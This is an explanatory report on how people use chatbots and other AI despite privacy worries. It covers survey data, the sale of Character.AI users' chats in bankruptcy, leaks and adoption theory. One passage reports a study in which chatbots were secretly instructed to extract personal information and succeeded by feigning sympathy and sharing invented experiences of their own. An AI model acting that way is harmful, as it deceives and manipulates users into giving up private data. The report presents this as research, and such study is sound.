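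Chatbots offer newer examples. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* summarises a KFF poll from early 2026, which found that 77% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about privacy. Yet about 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. These figures suggest but don't prove that people share such data despite their concerns. If half of all adults had used AI for health, the uploaders would make up about 20% of adults, and in theory they could all belong to the 23% who were not concerned.

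Pew's February figures are better evidence because they guarantee an overlap. Since 49% of adults used chatbots and 71% expected AI to make their information less secure, at least 20% of adults, or two-fifths of chatbot users, must have done both.

### Three replies to the paradox

Some researchers think that people misjudge the risk. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 chatbot users and found that many had a poor understanding of how the systems work and what happens to their data. A chatbot's design can also lead people to disclose more. In a 2025 experiment, Xiao Zhan and colleagues had 502 people talk to chatbots, some of which had been secretly instructed to extract personal information. These chatbots obtained much more of it than ordinary ones did. The most effective version replied with sympathy and shared supposed experiences of its own, without making people feel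 much more at risk.

Nora Draper and Joseph Turow offer a different explanation, digital resignation, in which people understand that companies collect their data but see no way to prevent it. In a 2015 survey by Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper, 58% of Americans agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. Agreement bias may have raised that share, since anyone who agrees with every statement would count as resigned. But people who knew more about marketing were more likely to be resigned, which is the opposite of what one would expect if people gave up their data out of ignorance.

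Similarly, in a later Pew survey, from 2023, about six in ten Americans doubted that anything they did to protect their personal information would make much difference.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove (2021) denies that the "privacy paradox" exists. A general concern about privacy reflects how much someone values it across their whole life, while handing over an email address is one decision about one risk. Someone can value privacy and still think a particular shop is harmless, just as someone can worry about road safety and still drive to work.

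Solove's argument fits chatbots well, because people may use them partly for privacy. Pew found that 35% of chatbot users, or about one American adult in six, use them to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. For example, a man may ask a chatbot about impotence to hide it from his doctor, his friends and perhaps his wife. The company that stores the chat may seem a much smaller threat than any of them. Pew Research Center's *Mixed comfort levels sharing personal health information with chatbots* (2026), which draws on the same survey, reports mixed feelings about sharing such information with chatbots.

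Solove's argument is weaker against the experiment by Norberg and colleagues. The students in it predicted what they would do with specific pieces of information, rather than just expressing a general concern, and they were still wrong. The gift card findings are also hard to explain without some misjudgement or inertia. Solove is probably right that most comparisons of polls with behaviour prove little, but people also misjudge their own choices, and resignation can explain why they don't correct these mistakes.

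Chatbot conversations suggest that people often disclose personal information without deliberately choosing to. Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) studied real conversations from people who had received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their chats released. Personally identifying details appeared in 48% of the translation requests and 16% of the requests to edit code. Someone who pastes in a letter to have it translated is thinking about the language, and shares the names and addresses in the letter as well. These users may have cared less about privacy than most, since they had agreed to share their chats.

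### The sale of Character.AI

A company that promises to protect its users' data can later go bankrupt and sell what it owns to pay its creditors. Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, often for weeks or months, and stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Its maker, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and the stored conversations may be among its more valuable assets.

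Two days later, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the filing as a notice that reserved their right to object later. According to the notice, more than 20 million people used the service each month.

In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI users' data. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which draws on a press release by California's attorney general, reports that they said the data included account details and chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. They said each chat was linked to a user's profile, and that the data also included internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it had flagged.

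The chats that Character.AI planned to auction were often intimate. Bell (2026) reports in *State AGs Are Trying To Stop Character.AI From Auctioning Off Users' Chat* that, according to officials, the sale would include explicit conversations with children. Users had also confided in characters that posed as therapists and physicians. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the only bidder disclosed by then was formed one day before the company chose it. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, asked the court to change the terms of the auction, according to Giella (2026) in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

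The dispute was partly about what the company had promised. The attorneys general quoted its privacy policy, which stated that "we do not sell" personal information. But ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Privacy Policy* reproduces another clause that lets the company disclose "certain information" in a merger or a sale of its assets. Few users who read the first clause would have guessed that the second existed. Lawyers can reconcile the two, since American privacy policies commonly use "sell" to mean trading data while the business is operating, and treat the transfer of the whole business separately.

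American bankruptcy law gives such promises some force. If a company's policy forbids passing personal information to outsiders, a sale must either respect the policy or go through a review in which an independent ombudsman advises the court on privacy. The genetic testing company 23andMe went through such a review in 2025. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri considered objections from several states and recommendations from the ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, then approved the sale to a non-profit organisation led by one of 23andMe's founders.

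Character.AI announced the result of its auction in early December 2026, in a statement titled *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The winning bid was more than $32 million and still needed court approval. The company said the service would keep running and user data would move with it, but the accounts and data of under-18s would not.

That exclusion resolves the most serious part of the objection, although it can't cover children who gave a false age when they signed up. Adults' conversations would still go to the new owner. Even if the entire price were for the data, and none of it for the brand or software, it would come to less than $2 for each of the roughly 19 million remaining American accounts, a tiny fraction of the $80 a month that Winegar and Sunstein's median respondent would have demanded.

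Before the bankruptcy, the states had also raised the issue of training. Kentucky's lawsuit alleges that Character AI reused existing user data to tune its model and concealed facts about its use of children's data, according to *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. No court has yet confirmed these allegations.

### Other exposures, and how worry compares with them

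Some chatbot conversations have become public through sharing features rather than hacks or sales of data. In August 2025 Forbes reported that Google's search results included more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users had pressed a "share" button to send a chat to someone, which created a web page that search engines could find. OpenAI had removed a similar feature from ChatGPT a few weeks earlier, although ChatGPT users, unlike Grok users, had ticked a box to make their chats discoverable.

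In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese company DeepSeek without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. Wiz did not show that criminals had read the data.

Companies routinely collect chats and use them to train AI, so people who expect this are correct. Exposures have also happened, but little public evidence shows how many users lost money, a job or a relationship as a result. Such harm is hard to count because a person whose secret gets out may never find out which company leaked it.

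Consumer losses to fraud are well documented, but AI's part in them is not. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. That total does not separate out losses to scammers who used AI, and victims often can't tell whether a message or voice was AI-generated.

None of this can show whether 71% is too high a share of people to be worried. Pew asked about the direction of change, not its size, so someone who expects a slight deterioration gives the same answer as someone who expects a disaster. But the Character.AI sale suggests that a different company may hold a user's chatbot conversations next year, a danger that is easy to overlook when deciding what to tell a chatbot.

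### Remedies and who uses them

Processing data on the device protects privacy most thoroughly, since a company can't leak, sell or train on a recording it never received. But the most capable models need far more computing power than a phone or speaker has, so many products handle simple requests locally and send difficult ones to the cloud.

Amazon used to let owners of a few Echo speakers process their voice on the device and send only the text of a request. It withdrew the option in March 2025, as it introduced a version of Alexa with generative AI, and said that fewer than 0.03% of customers had used it. That figure does not necessarily contradict the three-quarters in Arm's survey who preferred processing on the device. Most Echo models never had the option, and owners of the others had to find it in a menu and switch it on, while Arm's respondents only had to tick an answer.

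Opting out of training depends on the default in the same way. Online advertising shows how much defaults can matter. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du (2020) found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions went to people who had used the industry's scheme to opt out of personalised advertising. People had to know about the scheme and look for it. Since 2021 Apple has made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and by 2022 only about a quarter of users were agreeing, according to the analytics firm Flurry. The two systems cover different kinds of tracking, but the gap is far too large for that to be the main reason. Apparently, most people will refuse tracking when asked, but few will look for a way to opt out.

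Users can't see whether data they delete is really gone. In May 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September. In 2023 Amazon paid $25 million to settle FTC accusations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for too long and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. Deleting a chat also does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

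Some people delete their data when the threat is specific. After 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, about 1.9 million customers, or 15%, asked it to delete their genetic data within about three months. News outlets had reported the bankruptcy and what might happen to customers' data, and officials such as California's attorney general had published instructions for deleting it.

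## What people use AI for and where they accept it

People encounter everyday AI in different ways. Someone who opens a chatbot to plan a week's meals has chosen to use AI. Someone who searches for a recipe and finds an AI summary above the results is using AI that a company built into a familiar product. When an insurer's software assesses a claim, the customer is subject to AI that the insurer uses. People can easily close a chatbot and can scroll past a summary, but the customer may never find out about the insurer's software.

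### Chatbots

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots and 24% used them every day, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Pew's figure for chatbot use in August 2024 was 33%, but Pew asked then whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they ever use one. The old wording should have produced a higher figure, because it included people who had tried a chatbot and given up, who would probably say no to the new question. The real increase was therefore probably at least 16 points. By June the share was 51%, according to Pew Research Center (2026), a change too small to distinguish from chance.

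| Purpose, February 2026 | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% |
| Tasks at work | 38% of employed adults |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24% |
| Medical advice | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% |
| News | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Companionship | 4% |

Most people who use chatbots find them useful for practical things. About 61% of users (30% of all adults) say chatbots help their productivity, and about 10% say they hurt it. Few users notice any effect on their happiness or relationships. Chatbot use varies more by income than by gender. Among upper-income adults, 66% use chatbots, compared with 41% of lower-income adults, while men and women now use them at almost the same rate.

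The table probably understates some uses. In June, Pew asked chatbot users about eight specific health purposes instead of "medical advice". Half of them, or about a quarter of all adults, used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms. Before weighting, 1,306 of the 1,919 users chose at least one purpose, suggesting that about a third of adults use chatbots for health. Medical use is unlikely to have grown that much in four months. People remember more of what they have done when they see a list, and someone who asks what "elevated creatinine" means may not consider that medical advice.

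A KFF poll from late February, described by PBS, found that about three in ten adults had sought health information from AI in the past year. About eight in ten had sought it from a professional, so most people do not seem to be replacing their doctor with AI. PBS interviewed an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses chatbots to decide whether a complaint is worth taking time off for an appointment.

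### AI inside other products

More Americans read AI search summaries (60%) than use chatbots. Even if every chatbot user reads the summaries, 11% of adults read them without using a chatbot. That is more than one in five of the people who say they never use chatbots. Reading a summary is weak evidence of approval, though, because search engines put summaries where people look first.

About 35% of adults have a smart speaker and 37% a smartwatch. Fewer report having a doorbell (18%), robot vacuum (13%) or thermostat (11%) with AI features. Pew asked whether people had each of these three devices and then whether it used AI, so the figures leave out owners who didn't know that theirs did.

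Many people don't recognise the AI built into products they use. In late 2024, Gallup and the organisation Telescope found that 99% of American adults had used at least one of six common kinds of product containing AI in the previous week, such as navigation apps, streaming services and online shops. Nearly two-thirds did not realise they were using AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, about a third of adults thought they interacted with AI less often than several times a week, which must be an underestimate for most people with a smartphone.

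The term "AI" brings different things to mind now than it did at the time of Arm's surveys. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people which technology they thought of first, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. Polls about "AI" today are therefore more likely to collect opinions about chatbots than about the recommendations and spam filters people use without noticing.

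AI-made pictures and text are also hard to recognise. In a 2025 Pew survey by Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made something, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could.

### Europe and Asia

Official statistics for Europe, which are older than Pew's, show slightly lower use. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025. About 25% used it for personal purposes and 15% for work. The share ranged from 18% in Romania and 20% in Italy to 48% in Denmark. China's official internet information centre counted 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier and about 37% of the population.

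Online surveys give much higher figures. Japan's communications ministry reported in 2025 that 27% of Japanese respondents had used generative AI, compared with 81% in China, 69% in the United States and 59% in Germany. Pew's probability sample had put American chatbot use at 33% in August 2024. The ministry's survey covered more kinds of generative AI, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. People who answer online surveys are probably also quicker than others to try a chatbot.

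The same caution applies to EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), a survey of 18,152 people in 23 markets across Europe, Asia, the Americas, the Middle East and Oceania. EY is an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on AI. Across its three groups of markets, the share of people who had used AI in the past six months ranged from 77% to 94%. Those figures include route planning, recommendations and customer support, so they cover much more than chatbot use. EY also found that 26% had described symptoms to AI and asked for a diagnosis, up from 19% a year earlier.

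### What patients will accept

In the Pew healthcare survey by Yam and colleagues, most Americans accepted AI for some tasks, usually with a person checking the result. For translation, 52% wanted human review, 26% would let AI work alone and 12% wanted no AI. A solid majority accepted AI for scheduling, and about half or more accepted it for analysing scans or explaining test results if a person reviewed the work. For decisions on insurance claims, 46% wanted no AI and only 5% would let it decide alone.

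Acceptance seems to depend on the consequences of a mistake as well as on whether the task is office work or medicine. Insurance claims and appointment scheduling are both office work, but a wrong decision on a claim can leave a patient with a large bill, while a scheduling error can usually be fixed with a phone call.

In both 2022 and 2026, 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI for diagnosis and treatment, but the share who were comfortable fell from 39% to 30%. The 2026 question added a "not sure" option, which 10% chose, and this may explain the entire drop.

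A national poll by Ohio State University's medical centre found that the share of people open to AI as part of their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, according to Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026). People's own use of chatbots rose by about half over roughly the same period.

Age differences show the same split. This table combines Pew's February figures on chatbot use with the June figures on comfort given by Pasquini (2026), in *Appendix*, and by *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*:

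| Group | Use chatbots | Comfortable with their doctor using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 23% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 29% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 34% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 34% |
| Men | 50% | 36% |
| Women | 47% | 24% |
| Lower income | 41% | 22% |
| Upper income | 66% | 43% |

The youngest adults are almost three times as likely as the oldest to use a chatbot, but they are less comfortable with a doctor who uses AI. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to make patients' health worse rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, the share expecting better health rose by 8 points to 42%.

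These are group averages, so young people who use chatbots heavily may still be more comfortable with medical AI than other young people. But if chatbot use were the main reason people accepted medical AI, the young should be the most accepting group. Better-off people, by contrast, both use chatbots more and accept AI from their doctors more. They may trust the healthcare system more because it has served them better, or find it easier to get a second opinion.

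Many patients do not know whether they have already been subject to AI. In June, 16% of Americans said that a doctor or other provider had used it in their care, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. Most want to know, as Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report. The figures vary by task:

| Task | Provider should tell the patient about AI |
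|---|---|
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% |
| Analysing scans | 81% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% |

People can say yes to a question like this without committing to anything, so the absolute figures may be inflated. The 25-point difference between scheduling and diagnosis is more informative, because people answered both in the same format.

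### Roles for AI in society

Pew's 2025 survey found similar limits outside healthcare. Most people were willing to give AI at least a small role in forecasting the weather (74%), detecting financial crime and benefit fraud (70% each) and developing new medicines (66%). But 73% said it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, according to Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025). Most also opposed a role for AI in matchmaking.

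People who would accept only limited use of AI can still support "at least a small role" for it. Someone who would let AI flag a suspicious tax return for a person to investigate gives the same answer as someone who would let AI run the whole investigation. Pew Research Center (2025) also found that majorities were open to AI helping with their own daily tasks and wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

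### Why people accept some uses and reject others

High stakes make people more cautious, but they cannot fully explain which uses of AI people accept. A missed hurricane warning can kill people, and a false accusation of fraud can ruin a family. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. Yet seven in ten Americans accept AI in the search for benefit fraud. Most of them probably don't imagine themselves as suspects, whereas anyone with health insurance can imagine a rejected claim. In a CBS News poll that fits this explanation, majorities were uncomfortable with AI diagnosing illnesses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis.

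People are much more willing to accept AI when a person reviews its work. Two-thirds of people open to AI translation wanted a person to check it, and hardly anyone would let AI decide insurance claims alone. The surveys do not cover how thorough the check should be. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected with the help of an automated system. Cigna disputed the report, but few people who want human review are likely to mean a check that brief.

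Some people use chatbots for intimate problems, although many doubt that chatbots help. In June, 39% of Americans thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who turned to them because of loneliness, 19% thought they helped more and 27% were not sure. Opinion was more evenly split on stress, at 29% to 22%. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, found that majorities would trust only a human with emotional support. Yet one in five adults under 30 uses chatbots for emotional support or advice, and many chatbot users ask about health problems they are uncomfortable discussing.

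Some of this difference arises because the people who object to AI companions are mostly not the ones using them. Choice may also matter, since someone who confides in a chatbot can stop whenever they like, but a patient whose clinic replaces its counsellor with a chatbot may have nowhere else to go. In Pew's healthcare survey, 54% felt they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI, and 63% wanted more say.

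None of these surveys can show how much each factor affects acceptance, because the factors tend to occur together. Insurance decisions have high stakes and are hard to refuse, while translation is usually low-stakes and easy to check. A conjoint experiment could separate the factors by describing the same insurance decision with and without human review, a right of appeal and the option to refuse AI. If the option to refuse alone raised acceptance by 20 points, insurers could win over many customers without improving their software.

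### AI that buys and acts for people

An AI agent carries out a task with several steps, such as finding a flight and paying for it. In EY's survey, 16% of respondents said that in the past six months they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention. Ten per cent had used an agent to buy products, 11% had let AI refill a shopping cart and pay, and 11% had let it manage their money or do their banking.

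EY also asked how much independence people would prefer to give AI in various situations:

| Situation | AI acts alone | AI assists | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redeeming discounts or loyalty offers | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| Resolving customer service or billing problems | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| Home security | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Buying household items online | 19% | 46% | 36% |
| Financial investment decisions | 14% | 53% | 33% |

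People were most willing to let AI act alone when it could save them money or a wait on the phone, and least willing when it would spend or invest their money. For every task in the table, more people preferred AI as an assistant than AI acting alone.

EY's figures for actual use are probably too high. Someone with a monthly cat food subscription might say that AI refills their online shopping cart. Nine per cent said they had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi, but few cities had driverless taxis, so some were presumably counting cars that steer themselves on a motorway. Careless answers, which inflate the figures for rare behaviour most, may also have added a few points.

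EY gave each market equal weight, so the 16% does not describe the population of the 23 markets as a whole. EY's commercial interest is clearest in how it interprets the results. It tells business leaders that the question is no longer whether people will accept autonomous AI, but how quickly. The survey records only what people say they do, yet EY contrasts what people do with what they say. EY also chose its "Pioneer Markets" partly for their high use of autonomous AI and positive feelings about it, so its emphasis on people there using it more and feeling better about it partly reflects how the markets were selected.

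There is less independent evidence. Pew's February list of chatbot purposes does not include buying or booking, and the CBS poll measured comfort, not use. The discomfort it found with AI handling people's finances is consistent with EY's table, where only 14% would let AI make investment decisions on its own. Together, the two polls suggest that a minority has begun to delegate purchases and that most people want to approve anything important themselves.

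### Why half of American adults don't use chatbots

Non-use rises steeply with age, from 34% of adults under 30 to 77% of those aged 65 and over. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, asked non-users about five possible reasons:

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
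| Don't trust chatbots to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

At least 62% of non-users gave both lack of interest and privacy as major or minor reasons, so the table does not show what would change their minds. A retired man who sees no use for a chatbot may tick "privacy" because he does worry about it, even though a guarantee of privacy would not make him start using one. Companies and governments could easily overestimate how much privacy rules alone would increase adoption.

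Lessons might help the 29% who mainly lack the knowledge, if they are also interested. Embarrassment hardly matters by people's own accounts, though someone who fears being judged may not admit it.

Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start using chatbots within a year, including 40% who said "not at all likely". Another 16% thought it somewhat likely and 5% very or extremely likely. If everyone who thought it at least somewhat likely started and nobody stopped, the share of adults using chatbots would rise from 49% to about 60%. People's predictions about their own use are weak evidence, because they may start without planning to when a chatbot is added to their phone or word processor.

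It is therefore fair to say that Americans broadly accept AI for searching, routine work and other tasks they can check or abandon. They are not broadly willing to let doctors or insurers use AI to make important decisions for them, or to let autonomous agents make those decisions. About half of adults still do not use chatbots.

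## Why people use AI they worry about

In February 2026, 66% of Americans under 30 used chatbots and 48% expected AI to have a negative impact on society, so at least 14% did both. Theories of technology adoption can explain this overlap fairly easily, because most of them explain use by what a product does for its user and give little weight to what the user thinks it will do to everyone else.

### The Technology Acceptance Model

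The best-known theory is the Technology Acceptance Model, or TAM, which the information systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989. Companies were buying office software that their staff often ignored, and Davis wanted to predict which programs people would use. The model has five steps:

1. A person judges how much the product would improve their performance (perceived usefulness) and how little effort it would take (perceived ease of use).
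2. Ease of use adds to usefulness, since a tool that takes less effort leaves more time for the work itself.
3. Both beliefs shape the person's attitude to using the product.
4. Attitude and usefulness together shape the intention to use it.
5. Intention leads to use.

In the first test, 112 employees of an IBM laboratory in Toronto rated the usefulness and ease of use of an email program and a file editor. Usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with how much they used the software, and ease of use had a correlation of 0.45. Once Davis took usefulness into account, ease of use did little to predict how much they used it. People will put up with an awkward program if it does something they need, but they won't use a program they have no need for just because it is easy.

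Davis, Richard Bagozzi and Paul Warshaw then followed 107 business students who had access to a word processor. The program's perceived usefulness affected students' intentions to use it both directly and through their attitude, so a student could plan to use it without much liking it. But students' intentions after an hour's introduction only weakly predicted their use 14 weeks later (a correlation of 0.35).

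Later models added more influences. In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues included social influence (whether people who matter to the user expect them to use the product) and practical support such as training. In 2012 Venkatesh, James Thong and Xin Xu adapted the model for consumers by adding enjoyment, price and habit. Other researchers have added trust and perceived risk. *Factors influencing intention to use AI in business decision making*, for example, proposes a model for finance employees in Malaysia in which perceived risk makes attitudes worse and enjoyment improves them.

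Researchers usually estimate such models as weighted sums:

intention = aU + bE + cS + dT − eR

Someone can become much more worried about a chatbot and still use it more in the same year, if it also becomes more useful to them. Suppose their intention to use it is a weighted sum of usefulness, ease of use, social influence, trust and perceived risk, where usefulness has a weight of 0.5 and risk a weight of −0.1. If a news story about leaked chats raises their perceived risk by two points, their intention falls by 0.2, and a gain of 0.4 in usefulness cancels that out. These weights are invented, but *It's not the AI, it's us* (He, 2025) notes that existing theories often give worry only a weak or indirect effect on adoption.

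Research on AI broadly supports the model. Sage Kelly, Sherrie-Anne Kaye and Oscar Oviedo-Trespalacios reviewed 60 studies in 2023 and found that usefulness, ease, attitude and trust all predicted willingness to use AI. But in some cultural settings, people wanted human contact no matter how useful the AI seemed. *Modeling foreign language majors' adoption intention of Chinese GenAI tools* found that all the model's links, from ease of use through to intention to use the tools, held among language students.

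A weakness of most of this evidence is that researchers typically ask about usefulness, attitude and intention in one questionnaire, and someone who already likes chatbots will tend to give high ratings throughout. The correlations would also look much the same if people started using a chatbot for some other reason and then decided it was useful.

### Fears for society and choices for oneself

The technology acceptance model (TAM) defines usefulness by the user's own performance, so a fear of mass unemployment barely affects how useful someone finds AI. A copywriter may expect AI to destroy thousands of jobs in her profession, but refusing to use a chatbot won't save any of them, because agencies will still decide how many writers to employ according to what the software can do. She may also lose work to a rival who drafts twice as fast, so her fear could even be a reason to start using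 one.

Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth (2023) measured a similar conflict over social media. They asked American college students how much they would want to be paid to give up an app for four weeks. The average TikTok user wanted $59 to give it up on their own, but would have paid $28 for everyone at the university, themselves included, to give it up. TikTok would have seemed well liked on those campuses to anyone who looked only at how many students used it.

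The parallel is imperfect because a chatbot is useful even if nobody else has one. It fits best where people compete. For example, a student who thinks chatbots are ruining education may still use one if everyone else's essays are improving. The parallel is weaker for worries such as electricity use, since each person who stops using chatbots saves a little electricity. TAM also doesn't account for people who refuse to use AI on principle, knowing that their refusal will make no difference.

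### Age and gender

If familiarity brought approval, the heaviest users should be the least worried. In the United States they used to be. The table shows the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited about AI, from the June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center and earlier rounds:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% |
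| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Chatbot use grew in both groups, so increased use alone can't explain either change.

The under-30 group also changed over those three years, as about a quarter of its members turned 30 and younger people replaced them. For that turnover to explain the whole rise, concern would have to be 52 percentage points more common among the newcomers than among the people they replaced (13 ÷ 0.25). That is hardly credible, so many young adults must have changed their minds.

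Expectations for society show a similar age difference. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Some of this difference arises because older people were less sure. In the full report by Pew Research Center (2026), 21% of people aged 65 and over gave no view on AI's effect on society, compared with 8% of under-30s. Among those who gave a view, 52% of under-30s and 44% of people aged 65 and over expected harm, which narrows the gap between these two groups from 13 points to 8.

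Young people's own experience may contribute to their distrust of AI. About a quarter of adults under 30 said chatbots helped their creativity and 20% said chatbots hurt it, whereas older groups leaned towards "helped". But some of the distrust is probably not about AI. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, puts Generation Z's net trust in AI brands (the share who trust them minus the share who don't) at 4 points, compared with 18 for millennials, but Generation Z also trusts other consumer brands less.

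Women now use chatbots almost as much as men do, but they remain more negative about AI. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that chatbot use rose from 28% to 47% among women between 2024 and 2026, and from 39% to 50% among men. Yet 33% of women expected AI to affect them personally for the worse and only 17% for the better, while men were about evenly split (27% worse, 29% better). Women were also more likely than men to think AI was advancing too quickly (68% compared with 58%).

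Women may get less out of chatbots, or use them for different things. Thirty-five per cent of men and 25% of women said chatbots helped their productivity, which works out to about 70% of male users and 53% of female users. Men are also more likely to use chatbots every day (27% against 20%), so even if equal shares of men and women use chatbots, men may use them more.

In other groups, use and approval do go together. Seven in ten Asian Americans use chatbots, and they are the only racial or ethnic group in Pew Research Center's report in which more people expect personal benefit than harm (41% to 20%). The figures cover English speakers only. Such comparisons can't show whether use led to approval or approval led to use.

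### What happens when people start using AI

Experiments can separate the two by deciding at random who uses AI. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks in July 2023: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered questions about AI.

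People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, for themselves and in general. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Their fear of losing their own job did not change on average. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expect gains for themselves and disruption for others, which fits the gap between personal and societal views of AI.

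This is good evidence that a useful half hour with a chatbot improves opinions of AI, at least briefly. Participants gave their opinions right after the tasks, and all of them already had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used theirs. The year also matters because, as the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* points out, few workplaces had adopted such tools in mid-2023, and perceived job risk may rise as companies use them more.

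How people use AI also affects how much they accept it. *Use matters* (Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants spent three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT. Using it made them more accepting of AI, especially when they explored it with some guidance instead of working on a practical task. Guided exploration also encouraged the belief that technology can solve all major problems, and uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do. Greater acceptance therefore doesn't always reflect better understanding.

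*What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) studied 52 language learners who had a spoken conversation with an AI. Beforehand, 60% described themselves as sceptical or unsure. Afterwards, 75% were more positive, and the average change was 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But the attitude comparison included no one who had practised only with people, so some of the improvement could reflect a pleasant lesson or a wish to please the researchers.

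Studies that last longer find less enthusiasm. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed employees of a state transport department before and after eight weeks with an AI assistant. Average trust, ease of use and intention to use it hardly changed, but employees who became keener also gained trust, while some of the strongest early supporters lost it. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a study with three rounds of questions, participants became less confident that their data was safe as AI became part of their routine.

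Some attitudes to AI seem to come from outside the product. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026), in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times. People with consistently higher political trust, especially in the EU, were more positive and less negative about AI.

A first good experience with AI usually improves people's opinions of it, but there is little sign that approval keeps growing with use. This is compatible with the national polls, because even a lasting 8-point gain among new users would have moved overall American opinion by little more than 1 point since 2024. Better panel data should make this clearer. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a German research institute, surveyed an American panel about AI six times between September 2024 and July 2025, and described such data as scarce.

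### Labels, knowledge and disclosure

People may also use AI more readily when nobody draws attention to it. Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu (2024) showed American adults descriptions of products such as a smart television. The descriptions were identical except that one version mentioned artificial intelligence. People who read that version were less likely to say they would buy the product, apparently because they felt less emotional trust in it. The effect was stronger for risky purchases such as medical devices and financial services.

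These purchases were imaginary, and a shopper in a real store also sees the price and the reviews. When the market research firm Parks Associates asked about 4,000 Americans in 2025, 58% said AI features would make no difference to whether they bought a product, 24% said they would be less likely to buy it and 18% said more likely. Manuela Zehnle, Christian Hildebrand and Ana Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on how consumers respond to AI, from about 76,000 people. On average, consumers resisted AI, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and their resistance varied a great deal with the kind of AI. An AI label probably loses a company some customers, but far fewer than a bad product or a high price would.

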